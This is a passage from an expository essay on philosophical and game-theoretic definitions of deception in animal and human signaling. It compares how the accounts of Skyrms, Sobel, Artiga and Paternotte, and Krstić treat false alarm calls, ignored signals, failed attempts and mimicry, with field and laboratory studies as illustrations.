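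The nearest separating equilibrium pairs the rare signal 2 with state 2. Skyrms and Barrett point out that Birch's rule then makes signal 2 mean state 2, although the sender never sends it in that state, so every token would be false. They say signal 2 means state 3, which is more plausible, since the sender uses it only in that state and the receiver responds correctly. Birch's rule is also unstable here, because signals 2 and 3 would exchange meanings if the sender's use of signal 2 in state 3 rose from 49 to 51 percent.

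Skyrms and Barrett believe that they agree with Shea and colleagues about signal 1, which they take to mean "state 1 or state 2". They do agree, but only if the receiver divides its responses fairly evenly. In state 2, this receiver responds correctly to signal 1 only 1 percent of the time, compared with the third of the time that each player would succeed without signals. State 2 therefore has no weight, the signal means "state 1", and half of its tokens are false. If the receiver chose each act half the time, the signal would cover both states and every token would be true. On this account, whether a token is false depends on the receiver's habits rather than its response to that particular token.

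System 1.2, from the mating game, matters more for deception, because Fallis and Lewis class an Amphibious female's M1 as deceptive. In the nearest separating equilibrium each type has its own signal, so for Birch M1 means "Terrestrial" and the Amphibious female's M1 is false. Under the vector of benefits, M1 means "Terrestrial or Amphibious" and her signal is true, because M1 leads the male to the beach, where he gets 8 and she gets 10 whichever of the two types she is, against baselines of 6.7 and 4. Skyrms and Barrett's rule gives M1 no content, because only Purely Aquatic females share the male's interests and they never send it.

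Even a single account sometimes gives no definite answer about what a signal means. Shea and colleagues discuss a game in which the sender benefits from a signal only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2. They can give the signal one content for the sender and another for the receiver, but they have no settled way to combine the two. Birch describes a game with 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals each indicate one state and the last covers the other two. No separating equilibrium is clearly the nearest, yet it would be odd to deny that the 98 signals have meaning.

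Content also depends on how one divides up the states. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are different states, the call is false, but if both count as "large cat", it may be true. Birch leaves this problem unsolved. He suggests treating states as the same if they always yield the same payoffs, but notes that real payoffs vary so finely that few natural populations would then come near a separating equilibrium. Judging a single call false therefore still requires the choices that make it hard to assign the call a probability.

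### False signals and deceptive ones

A false signal need not be deceptive. In the partial pooling game the players have identical payoffs, so the sender gains nothing by misleading the receiver, even on an account where half the tokens of signal 1 are false. Shea and colleagues therefore count a false signal as deceptive only if it also induces the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. This condition still doesn't separate the trick from the mistake, since both were false calls with the same payoffs.

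A true signal can also deceive. Suppose the seeker's goal is equally likely to lie north or south, and two-thirds of witnesses are hostile and name the wrong direction. A seeker who hears "north" does best to go south. One hostile witness realizes this and double-bluffs, saying "north" when the goal is to the north. The seeker's probability for the true direction falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the seeker goes the wrong way. On Skyrms and Barrett's account, the helpful witnesses fix the meaning of "north", so the double bluff was true. If we use Birch's rule and break ties by current behavior, "north" means south in this population, which makes the double bluff false and the other hostile witnesses' statements true. We would normally say that the witness deceived the seeker by telling the truth, which is closer to Skyrms and Barrett's verdict.

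## Misleading signals that the receiver ignores

A false alarm call is still false even if every monkey that hears it keeps eating. But under Skyrms's definition, the call is deceptive only if it also moves the receiver's probabilities in the wrong direction and the sender gains from the response. An ignored call can fail either or both of these conditions, depending on how the receiver ignores it.

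### Four ways to ignore a call

Suppose a monkey gives a false alarm and four others stay where they are. One is asleep and doesn't hear it. Another hears it but has never learned what such calls indicate, so its expectations don't change. A third becomes slightly more wary, but not enough to leave its food. The fourth has just searched the ground and trusts what it saw over the call.

A modeler can treat unheard calls as noise, as Sobel (2019) does in *Lying and Deception in Games* by adding the probability that the receiver observes one message when the sender has sent another. Suppose receivers miss one call in four and take it for silence. At q = 1/8, they hear 9 of the 12 calls made in 40 occasions, and 6 of those are true, so the posterior after a call they hear is still 2/3. The other 31 occasions seem silent to them, and a predator is near on 2 of these. A monkey that misses a false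 call raises its probability for the true state, no predator, from 0.8 to 29/31, or 0.94. Judged by what this monkey observed, the call did not mislead it. Sobel instead averages over everything the receiver might observe. On average, a false call lowers the probability of no predator from 0.8 to 0.48, so it counts as misleading even on occasions when nobody hears it.

The posterior can't represent a monkey that hears a call and fails to update, unless the call carries no information. At q = 1/8, Bayes's rule gives a posterior of 2/3 whatever the receiver has learned. A false call doesn't mislead a monkey that keeps its prior of 1/5, but to describe such a monkey we need the receiver's own probabilities as well as the sender's strategy.

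Cases where the receiver overrides a signal with other evidence are easier to represent. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) imagine Alice telling Bob that it is midnight while both stand outdoors at midday. Bob can see the sun, so the lie does not change what he believes. Most evidence is less decisive. Suppose a monkey that searches the ground overlooks a predator one time in ten and never sees one that isn't there. After it searches and finds nothing, its probability for no predator is 40/41, or 0.98. If it then hears a call at q = 1/8, the probability drops to 5/6, still high enough for it to stay. The call has moved the monkey away from the truth, but the monkey is still closer to the truth than it was before the search. A definition can capture this by using the posterior given both the call and the search. Whether the call counts as deceptive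 then also depends on the receiver's other evidence, and can differ between two monkeys that hear the same call.

The wary monkey is the easiest to represent. It can be perfectly calibrated, and its response depends only on whether the posterior is high enough to make fleeing worthwhile.

### When false calls stop working

The posterior probability of a predator after a call is 1/(1 + 4q). When q = 1/2, it equals 1/3, the point at which fleeing and staying are equally good. When q = 1, it equals the prior of 1/5. The effect of a false call therefore changes at these two values of q.

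Below q = 1/2, receivers flee, and false calls meet all of Skyrms's conditions, as they did at q = 1/8.

When q is between 1/2 and 1, a false call still misleads. At q = 3/4, the sender calls on 24 of the 32 predator-free occasions and on all 8 occasions with a predator. A call lowers the probability that there is no predator from 4/5 to 3/4, but the receiver stays, as it would have without the call. The false call neither benefits the sender nor harms the receiver, so it is misleading but not deceptive.

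The false calls do harm on other occasions, when a predator does come and receivers ignore the true call too. The receivers then lose 10, and the sender loses the 4 it would have gained from their flight. Skyrms's conditions don't count this loss against the false calls, because they compare payoffs only in the state in which the sender sends the signal.

Whether a false call is deceptive also depends on how much the receiver has at stake. Suppose a mother carrying an infant would lose 16 instead of 10 by staying when a predator is near. She does best to flee whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 5/21, or about 0.24, so at q = 3/4 she flees at every call. A false call is then deceptive toward her but not toward the monkey beside her, although it changes the probability each assigns to a predator by the same amount.

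At q = 1, the sender always calls, so the call carries no information and neither misleads the receiver nor benefits the sender. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message doesn't depend on the state and the receiver's response doesn't depend on the message. Sobel notes that cheap-talk games, in which messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's response, always have one.

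The alarm-call game also has less extreme equilibria in which receivers ignore calls. At any q of 1/2 or more, receivers can do no better than stay, and the sender gets 0 whether it calls or not. False calls can therefore continue to mislead receivers without changing what they do, but they have no advantage over silence. If q drifts below 1/2, receivers start to flee again and false calls benefit the sender.

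An ignored signal can also meet the benefit condition without misleading anyone. In Game 2, Fallis and Lewis's two-state example, M3 is uninformative, and the receiver responds with A3, its best act without information. A sender that sends M3 in S2 gets 12, but would get 0 if the receiver were fully informed. The sender therefore benefits by Skyrms's baseline, but only from the receiver's ignorance, which M3 did not cause.

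### False calls at a price

Suppose that each call lowers the sender's payoff by 1.2, perhaps because calling interrupts its feeding. If receivers always ignored calls, the sender would gain nothing by calling and lose 1.2. Silence in both states is therefore an equilibrium, provided that receivers would not flee from a stray call.

There is also an equilibrium with calls. Let r be the probability that a receiver flees at a call. When no predator is near, a call gives the sender 3r − 1.2 on average and silence gives it 0. The sender is willing to mix the two only if these payoffs are equal, so

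r = 1.2 / 3 = 2/5

When a predator is near, a call gives the sender a payoff of 4 × 2/5 − 1.2 = 0.4, so it always calls. The receiver is willing to flee at some calls and ignore others only if the posterior is exactly 1/3, which requires q = 1/2. The receiver then flees at 40 percent of calls, as Wheeler's dominant capuchins did.

If each call lowers the sender's payoff by c, raising c doesn't make false calls rarer as long as c stays below 3. The receiver's payoffs keep q at 1/2, while r rises to c/3, so false calls succeed more often. Once c is above 3, a false call loses the sender more than it could gain. A true call still benefits the sender until c reaches 4, so when c is between 3 and 4 there is an equilibrium in which the sender calls only for predators.

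When calling reduces the caller's payoff by 1.2, every false call lowers the receiver's probability that there is no predator from 4/5 to 2/3. Receivers that stay have the same posterior as receivers that flee, so the call misleads both equally. The false calls are identical, and whether a receiver flees depends on chance. The caller gains a net 1.8 if the receiver flees and loses 1.2 if it stays.

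A false call gives the caller an average payoff of 0, the same as silence, so by that comparison the caller doesn't benefit. Skyrms's baseline, in which the receiver knows the state, is ambiguous here. If we assume the caller would still have called, the baseline is −1.2 and the false call counts as a benefit. If we let the caller stay silent when the receiver knows the state, the baseline is 0 and there is no benefit. We don't have to make this choice in Skyrms's examples, because signaling doesn't reduce the sender's payoff in them.

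Silence seems the better comparison, because the benefit condition is supposed to explain why misleading signals recur, and showing that a false call beats a call no sensible sender would make explains little. But the comparison with silence shows only that false calls do no worse than silence. The equilibrium explains why they persist. Fallis and Lewis rely on the same explanation for M1 from an Amphibious female in System 1.2, which earns only the average payoff in that state. By the same reasoning, the costly false calls are deceptive too.

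As a full strategy, however, this mixture of true and false calls yields the sender only 0.08 per occasion on average. The sender would get 0.56 if it called only for predators and receivers always fled. Fallis and Lewis found a similar result in Game 2, where a strategy that includes a signal Skyrms's definition classes as deceptive yields 5.8 on average, less than the 6 from full disclosure. In the alarm-call game, senders can't keep the 0.56 payoff, because receivers that always flee make false calls profitable.

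### Sobel's separate tests

Sobel separates questions that Skyrms's definition combines. The division follows the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished what a speaker says from how the audience interprets it and from its consequences.

Lying concerns only what the sender says. Sobel assumes that some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these". Such a message is a lie if the sender knows that the true state is not among them. If the alarm call's accepted meaning is "predator", a sender that calls when it knows no predator is near is lying at every value of q, even if the receiver ignores the call.

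Deception concerns the receiver's beliefs. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's probabilities after message m. The message is deceptive in state s if there is another message n such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, n gives s some probability, and the distribution ρ gives it none. The beliefs after m are thus the beliefs after n, diluted with beliefs that completely exclude the truth. With two states, this simply means that n would have given the true state a higher probability.

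For a false call, n is silence. At q = 1/8, the call leaves the probability of no predator at 1/3, while silence would have raised it to 1, so the equation holds with p = 1/3 and ρ assigning probability 1 to a predator. The call is deceptive because the sender could have left the receiver better informed. Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline, partly because a sender might then be unable to avoid deceiving a receiver that is odd enough.

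Under Sobel's definition, as Fallis and Lewis also hold, M1 from an Amphibious female is deceptive in System 1.2, where M2 would have left the male better informed. In System 1.1, M1 counts as harmless because the only other signal would rule out the female's true type. M1 would be deceptive there if she also had a signal that revealed her exact type. Sobel thus counts withholding information as deception when the sender could have disclosed it.

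A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an act that gives the receiver a higher payoff in that state. Sobel proves that in a two-state game a deceptive message is damaging if the receiver's best responses to it and to the better message have no act in common. At q = 3/4 the receiver stays after both a call and silence, so a false call is deceptive but not damaging. The United States Federal Trade Commission would not call that deception, since its guidelines require a material effect on the consumer as well as misleading conduct.

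A bluff is a deceptive message that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the state. Cheap-talk games have no bluffs, because every message gives the sender the same payoff when the receiver already knows the state. If calling doesn't reduce the monkey's payoff, a false call is therefore not a bluff, even if the monkey makes it to steal food. If calling reduces the payoff by 1.2, a false call is a bluff, because the monkey would not make it to an informed receiver. The monkey would not make a true call to an informed receiver either, but a true call is not a bluff because it is not deceptive.

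| False call | Lie | Deceptive | Damaging | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, q = 1/8 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Free, q = 3/4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Free, q = 1, silence would mean no predator | yes | yes | no | no |
| Free, q = 1, silence would mean nothing | yes | no | no | no |
| Price 1.2, q = 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under the bluff test, every costly false call is a bluff, whether or not the receiver flees. The test requires only that the message would be a poor choice if the receiver knew the truth, so the sender doesn't have to gain anything. But the result is sensitive to tiny costs, since adding a cost of even 0.001 turns a costless false call into a bluff.

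### Receivers who believe nothing and senders who expect belief

Sobel holds that a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores all messages, and this follows from the formal definition. If m is deceptive, the probability the receiver assigns to the true state after m is only p times the probability they would assign after n. Since p is below 1 and the probability after n is positive, the two messages must produce different beliefs. A receiver who ignores all messages has the same beliefs after each one, so no message can be deceptive.

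Sobel's example is a game that the economist Vincent Crawford studied. One player announces which of two moves she will make, then both players move at the same time, and one's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium her announcement reveals nothing and her opponent ignores it, so she may lie about her plans without deceiving anyone. When Crawford added some players who take announcements literally, the same lies could deceive them.

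The proof is about beliefs, and a message can change a receiver's beliefs without changing what the receiver does. At q = 3/4, monkeys stay after every call and every silence, but a false call is still deceptive by the formal definition. Sobel also writes that deception requires the receiver to respond differently to different messages. That is too strong if "respond" means "act", and Sobel gives an example of a deceptive message that doesn't change the receiver's action.

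A false call can be deceptive even if the receiver ignores it. At q = 1, the sender always calls, so a call leaves the probability of no predator at 4/5, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine what silence would convey. If receivers would take silence to mean that no predator is near, the sender could have raised that probability to 1 by staying silent, and its false call is deceptive. The call is not deceptive if silence would also leave the probability unchanged. Two populations can therefore have the same calls, beliefs after those calls and payoffs, yet differ in whether their false calls are deceptive, because their receivers would respond differently to a silence that never occurs.

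The basic definition uses the receiver's beliefs. When the sender and receiver see the situation differently, Sobel says to use the beliefs the sender attributes to the receiver. A sender may then act deceptively even if the receiver does not believe the signal. Suppose a monkey expects its false call to lower the receiver's probability that there is no predator to 1/3, but that probability would stay at 4/5 whatever the receiver heard. The equation holds for the beliefs the caller expects, again with p = 1/3, and fails for the receiver's actual beliefs. Whether the call counts as deceptive under the formal definition therefore depends on whose beliefs we use. Sobel notes that the intention to deceive then need not coincide with success in deceiving. The reverse can also happen. If a speaker is sure that nobody will take her joke seriously, she does not act deceptively given the beliefs she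 attributes to her audience, even if one listener believes her.

Using the sender's beliefs also separates two of the false calls that Skyrms's conditions could not distinguish. When the sender's information is imperfect, Sobel assesses lies by what the sender has observed. If we assess deception this way, a monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator does not act deceptively, because its call leads others to assign a higher probability to the state it believes is true than silence would. The monkey that calls to steal food does act deceptively. But the formal definition has no condition about the sender's aim, so a purposeless call is also deceptive if the caller knows that no predator is near and expects others to believe the call. This version also excludes fireflies, because it requires the sender to have expectations about its audience.

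Eilat and Neeman measure deception against what the receiver expects at equilibrium. On their definition, a sender deceives when she sends a message other than the one her equilibrium strategy prescribes and this gives the receiver different beliefs from those the prescribed message would have produced. They too conclude that a receiver who doesn't believe the sender cannot be deceived.

The main example has two states, 0 and 1, and the probability of state 1 is 1/3. The receiver wants to match the state and chooses act 1 if, after the message, state 1 has a probability of at least 1/2. The sender always wants act 1, which is worth 1 to her. If deceiving doesn't lower her payoff, the receiver ignores every message and she gets 0. If deceiving lowers her payoff by as much as it shifts the receiver's probability, she can reveal the state at equilibrium, because falsely claiming state 1 would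 gain her 1 from the act and lose her 1 for the deception. Her average payoff is then 1/3.

If the penalty for deception is high enough to rule it out, the sender can do even better with a strategy that includes some false claims. She claims state 1 whenever it obtains and half the time when it doesn't. The receiver's probability for state 1 after this claim is 1/2, so it chooses act 1, and she gets 2/3 on average. When the state is 0, the claim lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 2/3 to 1/2, raises the sender's payoff by 1 and lowers the receiver's by 1. Skyrms and Sobel would both class the claim as deceptive. Eilat and Neeman would not, because her strategy prescribes it and the receiver's beliefs already allow for it. Their definition suits a model of how reluctance to deceive can make promises about one's signals credible. As a general account, it faces the objection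 that Fallis and Lewis raised against McWhirter, that a known bluffer can still mislead.

### Exaggeration that receivers correct for

A receiver can also disregard a message's literal meaning and still learn from it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008), the state is a number, and the sender wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. Each message literally claims that the state is a particular number, and the sender's penalty for a false claim grows with its distance from the truth. Senders exaggerate anyway, and receivers correct for the exaggeration.

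Kartik uses a stock analyst as one example. Suppose a share is worth 50 and the analyst wants her client to value it at 55. Her loss is the squared distance between the client's valuation and 55, plus the squared distance between her claim and 50. Clients expect analysts to add 5, so they subtract 5 from any claim. If she claims 55, the client arrives at the correct value of 50, and her loss is 25 + 25 = 50. If she truthfully claims 50, the client infers 45 and her loss is 100. If she claims 60, the client infers 55, but the size of the lie makes her loss 100. She does best to claim 55, even though the lie adds 25 to her loss and doesn't deceive the client.

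By Sobel's definitions, her claim is a lie but not deceptive, because it leaves the client certain of the true value. Telling the truth would have been deceptive, because it would have left the client certain of a wrong value when another claim would have revealed the right one.

This example puts no upper limit on what the analyst can claim, but Kartik's model does, so senders in high states run out of higher claims to make. In the equilibria Kartik studies, senders in low states reveal their state through exaggerated claims, while those in high states all make the highest claim. When the state is high, receivers learn only that it is high, or which part of the high range it lies in. Claims approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows very large, and nearly every sender makes the highest claim as the penalty approaches zero.

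Some receivers don't correct for the sender's exaggeration. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study an audience in which sophisticated receivers decode the sender's claims and credulous ones take them literally. If the sender cares only about the average response, there is an equilibrium in which she exaggerates just enough to bring that average to the level she wants. Suppose lying carries no penalty, a quarter of the analyst's clients are credulous, and she wants them to value a share worth 50 at 55 on average. She claims 70, which the credulous clients believe, while the others correctly value the share at 50. If only one client in ten is credulous, she has to claim 100 to reach the same average, so she misleads each credulous client more when there are fewer of them.

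Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They consider such beliefs incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis, and they distinguish deception from poker bluffs, which exploit imprecise rather than incorrect beliefs. On this definition, the analyst deceives only her credulous clients. A calibrated monkey that flees at a false call when q = 1/8 would not have been deceived either, since its probability of 2/3 for a predator matches the sender's record. Yet the false call made its belief less accurate and made it lose its food.

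## Whether a failed attempt counts as deception

A monkey with no predator in sight gives an alarm call to get a rival's food, and the rival keeps eating. If the monkey planned the trick, it tried to deceive the rival. It is less clear whether the monkey deceived anyone, or whether its call was deceptive.

### Deceiving, trying to deceive and sending a deceptive signal

The philosophers James Mahon and Thomas Carson treat "deceive" as a success verb, which means that a person has been deceived only if she ends up misled. Artiga and Paternotte agree, and compare it with "convince", since a speaker has not convinced a listener who still doesn't believe her. Ordinary usage supports them, because "She lied to him, but he didn't fall for it" makes sense, while "She deceived him, but he didn't fall for it" sounds like a contradiction.

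This is a good argument about the verb "deceive", but it doesn't apply to the adjective "deceptive". A cook hasn't poisoned a guest who leaves the mushrooms uneaten, but the mushrooms may still be poisonous. Similarly, "deceptive" can describe what signals of a certain kind tend to do, or what they are for, so it can apply to a signal that fooled nobody.

The three descriptions of the monkey therefore require different evidence. Whether it deceived its rival depends on what happened to the rival, and only this description clearly requires a receiver who was misled. Whether it attempted to deceive depends on what it was trying to do. Sobel's test comes close to addressing this when it uses the beliefs the sender expects to cause. Whether the call was a deceptive signal depends on why monkeys give such calls or how the calls usually work.

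An attempt to deceive can also partly fail, as when a call misleads a rival slightly but doesn't make it leave its food. Artiga and Paternotte's later paper, *Deception as mimicry*, gives the example of a false forecast that only makes people more confident of rain they already expected. The paper suggests that raising the probability of a false representation may be enough for deception.

### A function that a call can fail to perform

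Artiga and Paternotte call a state M deceptive if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. M has the function of causing a misinformative state in someone, or of keeping someone from acquiring a piece of information.
2. M does lead to a misinformative state.

"State" is broad enough here to cover an insect's appearance as well as a monkey's call. As they point out, a failed attempt to deceive meets the first condition but not the second. The ignored alarm call is therefore not deceptive on their definition, even if its function was to mislead the rival.

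Functions in their sense are etiological, meaning that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. A screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone designed it to do that, and it has this function even if nobody ever uses it. Biological traits get their functions from natural selection instead of a designer. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts were successful, so only pumping is the heart's function.

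This explains how a single call can have a function it fails to perform. Suppose monkeys give false alarms near food because enough earlier ones made rivals leave their food behind. Monday's call then happened partly because of those successes. Its function is to mislead the rival, even if the rival is asleep, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping.

The earlier successes don't have to outnumber the failures. In the costly version of the alarm-call game, for example, false calls persist even though three in five fail.

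Artiga and Paternotte's definition also uses function in place of the benefit and harm in Skyrms's definition. They think deceivers usually gain and their victims usually lose, but they don't require it. They imagine fire ants that mark a queen with a chemical signal for an intruder, so that other workers kill her. This harms both the ants that mark her and the workers they fool, and the behavior could spread only by helping relatives. Artiga and Paternotte class this as deception, though they found no real animal that harms itself by deceiving. Human examples are easier to find, and they cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some people told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else much more.

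A mistaken alarm call also misleads, but misleading is not its function. Artiga and Paternotte explain that alarm calls exist because they have often enough carried information about predators. But the call a monkey gives to steal food may sound the same as a genuine warning, so an observer has to know what triggered a particular call to tell what it is for. If a shadow triggered it, its function is to warn, even though there is no predator. If the monkey called because it saw a rival's food, the function is to steal. Considering the trigger distinguishes two false calls that have the same payoffs and the same effect on the receiver, which Skyrms's conditions could not do. It also makes deception harder to identify, because an observer can usually hear the call but not see its cause.

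### Whether Krstić requires success

Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, calls a person's behavior deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. The behavior need not succeed, so this definition would cover a lie that nobody believes. For interpersonal deception, he also requires that the behavior mislead someone, and for self-deception, that the person end up misled. He contrasts deceiving someone, which is a success, with making an error, which is a failure. His position matches ordinary usage, in which behavior can be deceptive without deceiving anyone.

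Krstić's fuller analysis is less clear. Under it, an organism engages in deception through a behavior when the behavior has some result in a given context, produces that result by misleading, has the function of misleading there, and for that reason contributes to misleading. The last condition seems to require that the behavior actually mislead on that occasion. Yet when Krstić applies it to *Photuris* fireflies, he says only that the males tend to be misled, and a tendency is a property of the signal type. If a male ignores a female's flash, she therefore meets the condition only if it applies to the signal type rather than to her particular flash.

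He also separates a behavior's function from its further result. On his view, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is the result. When a Western hognose snake plays dead, the function is to mislead, and the result is that predators go away. Likewise, a swindler who lies about an investment scheme wants to get the victim's money by misleading him. The victim may see through the lie, or he may believe it but have nothing to invest. The swindler gets no money in either case, but he has failed to deceive only in the first.

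A behavior can also have the function of misleading even when no one intends it to mislead. Krstić's example is the women of Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to widen their pupils because wide pupils were thought beautiful. People's pupils widen when they look at someone who attracts them, so according to Krstić, the women's wide pupils gave a false impression of sexual interest, which made them look more attractive. The women couldn't have intended this because they didn't know about the effect. Krstić's conclusion depends on this explanation being right, because if admirers simply liked large, dark eyes, the practice didn't work by misleading them.

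Krstić lets the same behavior have different functions in different contexts. One of his examples is Kitui, the vervet monkey that gave leopard alarms to keep a rival male away. Krstić describes the context as one in which no leopard is present, and says the alarm's function in that context is to mislead. But this description also fits a case where Kitui mistakes a bush for a leopard, which Krstić doesn't count as deception. To exclude the mistake, he has to include what triggered the call in his description of the context.

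### Deception without signals

*Deception as mimicry* revises the functional definition. A trait deceptively mimics a model if the trait's function is to cause the same representational state in a receiver as the model would, but with false content, by partly copying the model. A "representational state" is any inner state that can be accurate or inaccurate, so it need not be a belief. For example, the shape and color of a stick insect have the function of making a bird represent the insect as a branch.

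Artiga and Paternotte's revised definition has no success condition, and they also omit that condition when they restate their earlier definition. A stick insect that a sharp-eyed bird finds and eats is still a deceptive mimic, although it did not deceive that bird. Artiga and Paternotte also no longer count merely keeping someone from acquiring a true representation as deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad and look alike, so a bird may be unable to tell which one it has met. But the bird doesn't represent anything falsely, and they class the resemblance as hiding the truth rather than deception.

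They argue that theories of deception should not center on signals, and give the example of the stick insect, which no more sends a signal than a branch does. They grant that a theorist might treat such cases as marginal, and rely more on a different objection. The players in a signaling game have strategies and payoffs but usually no representations of the world. A definition of deception by the features of the game therefore leaves out the receiver's false representation, which they consider essential. Their example is a double bluff, in which a speaker truthfully tells a distrustful listener that a road is dangerous so that she will think it safe.

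Sobel adds the receiver's beliefs to a signaling game. Artiga and Paternotte accept that such models are possible in principle but expect them to be difficult to build. Their objection is strongest for failed attempts. To know whether the monkey deceived its rival, we need to know whether the rival believed that particular call. The posterior doesn't settle this, because it is the same for every false call of a given type.

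### Tricks with no history

Artiga and Paternotte's point about sudden mutants also applies to the first *Photuris* female that misled a *Photinus* male and ate him. No earlier flash had misled a male, so on their account hers lacked the function of misleading and was not deceptive. This result is odd, because later males who were misled and eaten in the same way do count as deceived.

Learning can give a signal the history it needs to have a function faster than natural selection can. Krstić allows functions to come from natural selection or a comparable process, and reinforcement seems to qualify. For example, the urn that starts with 7 balls for silence and 1 for calling gains 3 balls for calling after each successful false alarm. After one success, 3 of the 4 balls for calling come from that success, so the probability that the next false call is made because an earlier one worked is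 3/4. After three successes, it is 9/10. If failures leave the urn unchanged, a later call that a rival ignores still has this history. The function develops gradually, which partly answers the question of when an accident becomes a deceptive habit.

A speaker's intention can give an utterance a function immediately. Artiga and Paternotte's example is Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship, which had the function of causing a false belief because he intended it to. They say he deceived those who believed him, so the same utterance deceived some hearers and failed to deceive others.

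*Deception as mimicry* extends this to lies in words that nobody has used before. Such a lie copies what an honest speaker would have said. Artiga and Paternotte compare it to a caterpillar that looks like a snake without resembling any particular species of snake. This stretches the idea of a model, because any false sentence copies one that someone might have uttered honestly. What makes the sentence deceptive then seems to be mainly the liar's intention.

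Other functional theories are stricter. Artiga and Paternotte contrast their view with that of the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who holds that a thing can have a function only if it is a reproduction of something earlier. On his view, an intention that occurs only once provides no function.

On their more liberal view, whether the monkey's one-time trick had the function of misleading its rival depends on the monkey's mind. The call had that function if the monkey was able to plan to mislead its rival and did so, but not if it lacked that ability, whatever the call's effect. Yet one reason they give for a functional account is that it is often hard to tell whether a primate deceives intentionally. They can leave this question open if the behavior recurs, because selection or learning may have given it a function anyway, but not if the trick has no history.

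The table applies the distinctions to five cases. Function here means etiological function, and a receiver counts as deceived only if the act's function was to mislead.

| Act | Intended to mislead | Function of misleading | Deceived someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie that the hearer believes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lie that the hearer rejects | yes | yes | no |
| *Photuris* flash that a male ignores | no | yes | no |
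| First *Photuris* flash, which a male approaches | no | no | no, only misled him |
| Honest mistake that the hearer believes | no | no | no, only misled him |

### False alarms in the wild

In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) tested whether wild tufted capuchins use alarm calls in a functionally deceptive way to take food. Wheeler predicted that, if they do, subordinates should give more false alarms than dominants, and false alarms should be more frequent when food is scarce or easy to contest. These predictions concern who calls and when, and they can hold even if a given call fails, so support for them is also evidence about the function of failed calls.

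Skyrms and Barrett report that the urgent alarm consists of two or more hiccup calls in quick succession. The monkeys gave alarm calls ten times as often as normal when bananas were on the feeding platforms, according to Discover's *Do tricky monkeys lie to their companions to snag more bananas*.

Only about 28 percent of the deceptive calls brought the caller more food by making dominants flee: about 40 percent caused flight, and about 70 percent of those led to more food. The 60 percent that caused no flight failed to move a rival, but they may still have misled one, since a change in what a monkey expects is harder to observe than flight.

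Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, considered two explanations for why so many calls failed. Listeners might hear a subtle difference between false alarms and real ones, or they might respond less to any alarm when they are competing for food. They compared the sounds and then played both kinds of call to capuchins that were not competing for food. The acoustic differences were minimal at most, and the false alarms caused antipredator reactions as often as the real ones. This counts against the idea that false calls fail because they are poor imitations. A call that fails beside a banana platform could have worked elsewhere, so its success rate depends on whether one groups it with calls near food or with all calls that sound like it.

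Competition does not have this effect in every species. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a free-ranging band while people fed it. The researchers found evidence of deceptive alarms, most often from adult females. But the monkeys responded to alarm calls more when competition was high, and the researchers found no direct evidence of any strategy against deception.

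Other receivers respond differently to different callers. Siberian jays give warning calls when they see a perched predator, but intruding neighbors also give these calls when there is no predator, to get at food. For *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The breeders fled sooner and returned later when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. A neighbor's false alarm may therefore fail where the same call from a former group member would succeed, and a single success rate for all false warnings would hide this difference.

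A resemblance can even fail with an entire species of receiver. African cuckoos look like hawks, and they lay their eggs in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, among other birds. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* reports that drongos responded the same way to models of a hawk and a cuckoo, but that the cuckoo's appearance gave it no advantage. The drongos may have treated the hawks as cuckoos. If the cuckoo's plumage persists because it fools other birds, its function can still be to mislead, even when a drongo sees it.

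On Artiga and Paternotte's account, a signal whose function is to deceive birds would eventually lose that function if it no longer fooled any. They adopt Godfrey-Smith's view that a function must explain why a trait has lasted in the recent past, and they admit that there is no principled limit on how recent. A signal type can therefore remain deceptive through many failed tokens, but not if they keep failing indefinitely, whereas a liar whom nobody ever believes is still trying to deceive.

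Fork-tailed drongos use false alarm calls to steal food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes pied babblers that gain protection by responding to drongo alarms but lose food to the false ones. In field research in the Kalahari published in 2014, Tom Flower and colleagues found that drongos also mimic the alarm calls of other species. A drongo that tries to rob the same target again often changes its call, especially after a failed attempt. In playback experiments, babblers responded less when the same alarm was repeated, but kept responding when the alarm changed.

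The drongo's failures thus help to explain why its wider strategy succeeds. A particular imitation may have stopped working on a particular babbler, while the practice of giving false alarms and varying them still gets the drongo food. On an etiological account, even a newly learned imitation could get its function from this practice, which has a history although the drongo has never stolen food with that sound before.

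### Lies and strategic truths in the laboratory

An experiment that the economist Uri Gneezy published in 2005 gave people a reason to deceive and recorded both the message and the response. A sender knew how much money each of two options would pay both players, while the receiver had to choose an option without knowing any of the amounts. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. The sender could tell the receiver either that option A would earn the receiver more or that option B would. Each version of the game had 75 pairs of players.

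| Option A: sender, receiver | Option B: sender, receiver | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% |

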